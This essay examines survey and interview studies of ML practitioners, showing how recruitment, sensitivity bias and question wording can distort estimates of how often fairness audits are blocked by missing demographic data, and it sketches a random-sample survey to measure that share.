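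Suppose researchers invite 1,000 teams that build models. In 300 of them, someone has tried to compare results between groups and found that the team lacked the data. Six percent of these blocked teams reply, compared with 2% of the others.

| Team's situation | Teams | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to compare groups but lacked the data | 300 | 18 |
| Never tried, and lacks the data | 400 | 8 |
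| Has the data | 300 | 6 |
| All teams | 1,000 | 32 |

Blocked teams sent 18 of the 32 replies, which gives an estimate that 56% of teams are blocked. The true figure is 30%, so the estimate is too high even if every respondent tells the truth.

The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two response rates. With 300 blocked teams and 700 others, the odds that a team is blocked are 0.43. Blocked teams are three times as likely to reply, so the odds among the replies are three times as high, at 1.29 (18 to 14). Researchers who knew the ratio of response rates could divide these odds by three and recover the true share of 30%. With snowball sampling they can't know that ratio, because nobody knows who received the invitation.

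Inviting more teams wouldn't correct the error. With 10,000 teams invited and the same response rates, 180 of 320 replies would come from blocked teams, which is still 56%. The margin of error would shrink from about 17 points to about 5, so the wrong answer would look more precise. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among adults in India in 2021 with official records. A non-random survey with about 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey with about 2,700.

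Holstein and colleagues contacted teams that the press had criticised, and Andrus and colleagues looked for people who had probably tried fairness techniques. Both methods probably exaggerate the share of teams that are blocked. Boufaied and colleagues didn't mention fairness when recruiting, and only two of their 26 interviewees described anything close to blocked access. Recruitment could explain much of the difference between these studies, although the interviewers also asked different questions.

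The same recruitment can also lead readers to underestimate how many teams lack demographic data. In the table, 700 teams lack the data, but 400 of them have never tried to compare groups, so they have no failed attempt to report. A reader who took the survey's 56% as the share of teams without demographic data would get a figure 14 points too low.

Refusals to take part are harder to interpret. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), a study of systems built on language models, draws on interviews with only 12 practitioners. Others often declined because of non-disclosure agreements or similar concerns, and some of the 12 wouldn't answer certain questions. A company that is strict about interviews may also be strict about who sees demographic data, in which case the study misses blocked teams. But a company that has the data and found an embarrassing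 disparity also has a reason to refuse, so the study may miss teams that weren't blocked as well.

### What employees say about their employers

People who do take part may distort their answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that this happens only when respondents have an audience in mind, think that audience could learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence for not giving it. They include employers among the audiences that respondents may fear.

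An employee interviewed about bias at work could easily meet all four conditions. Promises of anonymity make it less likely that an employer will learn what the employee said, but Andrus and colleagues sometimes interviewed several people from one organisation on the same call, so participants could hear each other's answers.

An employer would probably prefer "we wanted to check for bias but couldn't get the data" to "we never thought about it" or "we found bias and left it alone". Missing data is also a comfortable explanation for the employee, because the cause lies with the law, another department or the users. People at technology companies are therefore likely to report missing data as an obstacle more often than it really is one. *Sensitive questions in surveys* reports that misreporting depends partly on whether a person has anything embarrassing to report, so teams that found a disparity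 and did nothing may be the least candid.

Lenders' staff have a reason to understate gaps in their data and overstate their testing, because saying they can't test for discrimination would be admitting that the bank fell short of what regulators expected. Black and colleagues acknowledge that legal sensitivities and a wish to give socially acceptable answers may have led interviewees to leave things out.

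Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments to estimate how large such distortions usually are. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people must have counted the sensitive statement, but no individual has had to admit that it applies to them.

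The difference between the two methods was typically below 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. A bias of that size would matter less than the 26-point error from recruitment in the example. However, the experiments covered topics such as vote buying, prejudice and drug use, so they are only a rough guide to what employees say about their companies. Some distortions are also much larger. Blair and colleagues cite an analysis in which 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use.

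There is some evidence that practitioners were candid. Some of their answers were unflattering to their employers, so loyalty can't have shaped every answer. In Holstein and colleagues' anonymous questionnaire, 36% said their team didn't prioritise fairness at all. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some had gone undetected. Interviewees told Andrus and colleagues about lawyers who worried that the results of bias tests might end up in court.

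### What the questions measured

The studies differ on what counts as demographic data. Andrus and colleagues gave interviewees a deliberately broad definition that covered race, sex, social class, geography, and likes and dislikes that might act as proxies. Holstein and colleagues' questionnaire item was about demographics "at an individual level". A company that knows only which region each user lives in has demographic data under the broad definition, but might say it has none if asked about race or sex.

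The wording of the question can matter just as much. Suppose that 90 of 100 teams have data on gender, 20 of those also have data on race, and the other 10 teams have no demographic data. Only 10 teams would report a problem if researchers asked whether they had any demographic data, but 80 would if asked whether they lacked some of the data they needed to compare groups by race and gender. This may explain why almost all of Andrus and colleagues' participants reported a barrier, although many of their companies had data on gender and age.

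Hypothetical questions make the problem look larger in some studies and smaller in others. For example, the 70% in Holstein and colleagues' questionnaire wanted a tool but may never have tried an audit. In the lending study, the interviewers invited people to answer "in the hypothetical" so that nobody had to reveal confidential legal advice. This probably made lawyers more willing to talk, but they may have described how a bank is supposed to test its models instead of what the bank did. Andrus and colleagues avoided this weakness in their main questions by asking about actual attempts to use the data.

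The list of possible answers can also distort a survey's results. Holstein and colleagues drew their list from their interviews and let respondents add their own answers, but ticking a box is easier than describing an obstacle that isn't listed. Respondents therefore tend to report the problems that interviewees raised, including missing data, more readily than unlisted ones.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a survey of companies, acknowledges that some of its questions had no "Not applicable" option, which may have affected the answers. If a questionnaire without that option asked how much missing demographic data hindered a team's audits, teams that had never attempted an audit could not answer accurately. Some would probably choose the middle of the scale, and the researchers would count them as moderately hindered.

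### Which workplaces the studies cover

Boufaied and colleagues compared ten earlier studies of practitioners and found that five gave little or no information about which countries the participants' projects were in. The others covered between one and nine countries. This gap is especially serious for research on missing demographic data, because a team's access to ethnicity records depends heavily on national law. About 80% of Andrus and colleagues' participants worked in the United States, whereas Veale and colleagues' interviews covered five other countries.

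Large companies are overrepresented. Holstein and colleagues interviewed people at major technology companies, and the lending study included nobody from a small institution. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* covers only companies with annual revenue above $499 million. Andrus and colleagues had a more even mix, with 55% of participants at companies with more than 1,000 employees. A large company is more likely to have lawyers who refuse a request for data, but also more likely to have the staff and records for an audit. Adding small companies could therefore raise or lower the share of blocked teams.

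The main studies of missing demographic data are also old for the field. Veale, Holstein, Andrus and their colleagues finished their interviews before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many teams now build products on language models that another company trained. These teams may know little about their users and nothing about the training data, so missing data could have become more common. But they can test for some kinds of bias by naming a person's demographic group in the prompt. The older studies can't show which change matters more.

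Many of the researchers had links to the industry. Holstein and colleagues all had ties to Microsoft Research, where one of the lending study's researchers also worked. The Partnership on AI, which was partly funded by industry, paid for Andrus and colleagues' work, and their senior author had moved to Sony AI by the time it was published. Researchers in this position might prefer to report that companies lack data rather than interest.

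There is little sign that the researchers' industry links influenced what they reported. Both papers on technology companies describe low priorities and poor incentives as well as missing data. The lending study was co-written by staff of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Upturn, two organisations that might be expected to lean against the industry. The links probably affected whom the researchers could reach more than what they chose to report.

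### Whether the studies confirm one another

Black and colleagues write that studies of responsible AI in practice have begun to report overlapping findings. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the studies were more independent, but they share methods, researchers and perhaps participants.

These studies build on one another, which is normal in research, but it means that later interviewers knew which problems to listen for. Holstein and colleagues borrowed a question from Veale and colleagues about whether anything surprising or unexpected had happened, and thanked Veale in their paper. Andrus and colleagues built on both studies and noted that their result on access to data "mirrors" the responses Holstein and colleagues collected. Wesley Deng, who co-wrote the lending study, had earlier written three papers with Holstein on practitioners.

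The two studies of technology companies may also have drawn on the same workplaces, because both teams found participants by searching the news and asking contacts for referrals. Both promised anonymity, so nobody outside the teams can check whether the same companies, or even the same people, appear in both studies.

Participants within a single study aren't fully independent. Holstein and colleagues' 35 interviewees came from 10 companies. If company policy decides who may collect data on race, the interviews cover at most 10 separate policies. Questionnaires that spread among colleagues have the same problem. With 267 independent respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. If those respondents came from 40 companies and everyone at a company gave the same answer, the margin would be about 15 points.

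The studies' most convincing shared finding is that many teams give fairness a low priority. Holstein and colleagues probably reached unusually motivated people, which should have made this problem look less common, yet more than a third of their respondents reported it. Boufaied and colleagues recruited people without mentioning fairness and found much the same.

The two studies' agreement about lenders is also fairly persuasive. Andrus and colleagues' participants in finance said that a compliance team tested finished models while engineers couldn't see the demographic data. Black and colleagues heard the same from a larger group of lawyers, engineers and regulators. Both groups could describe the arrangement in detail, and it doesn't make lenders look especially good.

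The claim that missing demographic data is a leading obstacle has weaker support because it comes mainly from the two studies that recruited people who had tried fairness work at technology companies. The same recruitment bias could have produced both results.

### What a non-random sample can support

The interviews still have value. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, call it "generally capricious" to dismiss a study because its sample isn't random, especially when the study is mainly qualitative. They say this even though they found that random samples are rare in their field and argue that this has left the field with a "generalizability crisis".

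Their two positions are compatible because interviews and surveys support different kinds of conclusion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how programmers review code written by AI, uses a non-random sample for "analytical generalization", which means reasoning from one case to others with similar conditions, without estimating how many there are. For example, in many of Andrus and colleagues' interviews, practitioners recalled requests for data that stalled over whether the data was necessary. The same obstacle could arise in any company that demands proof of need before it approves a request. A few good accounts are enough to discover this obstacle, but 1,000 more wouldn't show how many companies have such a rule unless they came from a representative sample.

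The researchers were mostly open about these limits. Veale and colleagues said they wanted variety rather than a representative sample, and Black and colleagues said their sample didn't represent everyone who works on fair lending. This compares well with common practice. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviews 44 AI papers that use surveys and criticises inconsistent reporting of details such as who took part and how they were recruited.

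The defence is weaker for Holstein and colleagues' questionnaire, because they meant it to investigate the "prevalence and generality" of what they had heard in interviews. The questionnaire also relied on contacts and volunteers, so it couldn't correct for the bias in the interviews.

### A survey that could measure prevalence

A better survey would start with a defined population, such as every organisation in one country that used a machine-learning model to make decisions about people in the past two years. Because a complete list of these organisations probably does not exist, researchers could draw a random sample from the national business register, add public bodies, and ask each organisation whether it qualifies.

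Paid panels are easier to use and reach people outside the researchers' own networks, but their members have still volunteered to answer surveys. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) recruited 99 of its 130 survey participants through Prolific, which had no direct filter for AI practitioners, so the study relied on screening questions.

If the true share of blocked teams is about 30%, researchers need about 320 completed responses for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If one organisation in five qualifies and half of those reply, researchers would have to contact about 3,200 organisations. That is far more work than posting a survey link, but a national statistics office could easily do it.

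A statistics office would also be a good sponsor. *The presentation of a web survey* notes that people respond more readily to government agencies than to other sponsors. The law should bar the office from passing answers to regulators, since companies might otherwise hide what the survey is meant to find.

The invitation should describe the subject as testing machine-learning systems, without mentioning missing data. Payment might bring in people with less interest in the topic, an idea that *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* sets out to test. Payment may work poorly here, because many people interviewed about lending declined $50 under their employers' rules.

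Each organisation would list its recent models that affect people, and the researchers would pick one at random. This prevents respondents from choosing the project with the best story. Someone who worked on the chosen project would then answer the same questions as everyone else:

1. Did anyone consider comparing the model's results between groups, and if so, which groups?
2. For sex, age, ethnicity and disability in turn, did the organisation have records about individuals, and could the team use them?
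3. Did anyone ask to collect or use missing data? Who decided, and what reason did they give?
4. Did the team make the comparison, and with what data?

The answers would distinguish teams that tried and failed from teams that lack the data but never tried. They would also show whether a team lacked all demographic data or only some of it, such as ethnicity.

Even a random sample can mislead if many organisations don't reply. If half reply and 30% of those are blocked by missing demographic data, the share among all the organisations could be from 15% to 65%, depending on the half that didn't reply. The researchers should therefore choose some of the non-responders at random and try harder to reach them, perhaps with a short telephone interview.

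Finally, they should check some of the answers against documents, such as data requests, privacy assessments, audit reports and the list of columns in the project's database. Suppose they check 60 randomly chosen projects, and the teams on 20 of them said they were blocked. The documents confirm 15 of these reports and show that 3 of the other 40 projects were also blocked. The corrected figure is 18 of 60, or 30%, not the 33% the teams reported.

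A list experiment could also reduce dishonest answers, but it would need a much larger sample to be as precise as a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, its margin of error might be about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Documents also show whether an honest respondent was mistaken, which a list experiment can't do.

Documents also have gaps, because a manager may refuse a request in conversation and lawyers may withhold their advice as confidential. If no document supports a team's account, the researchers should interview a second person from the project before concluding that the account is wrong.
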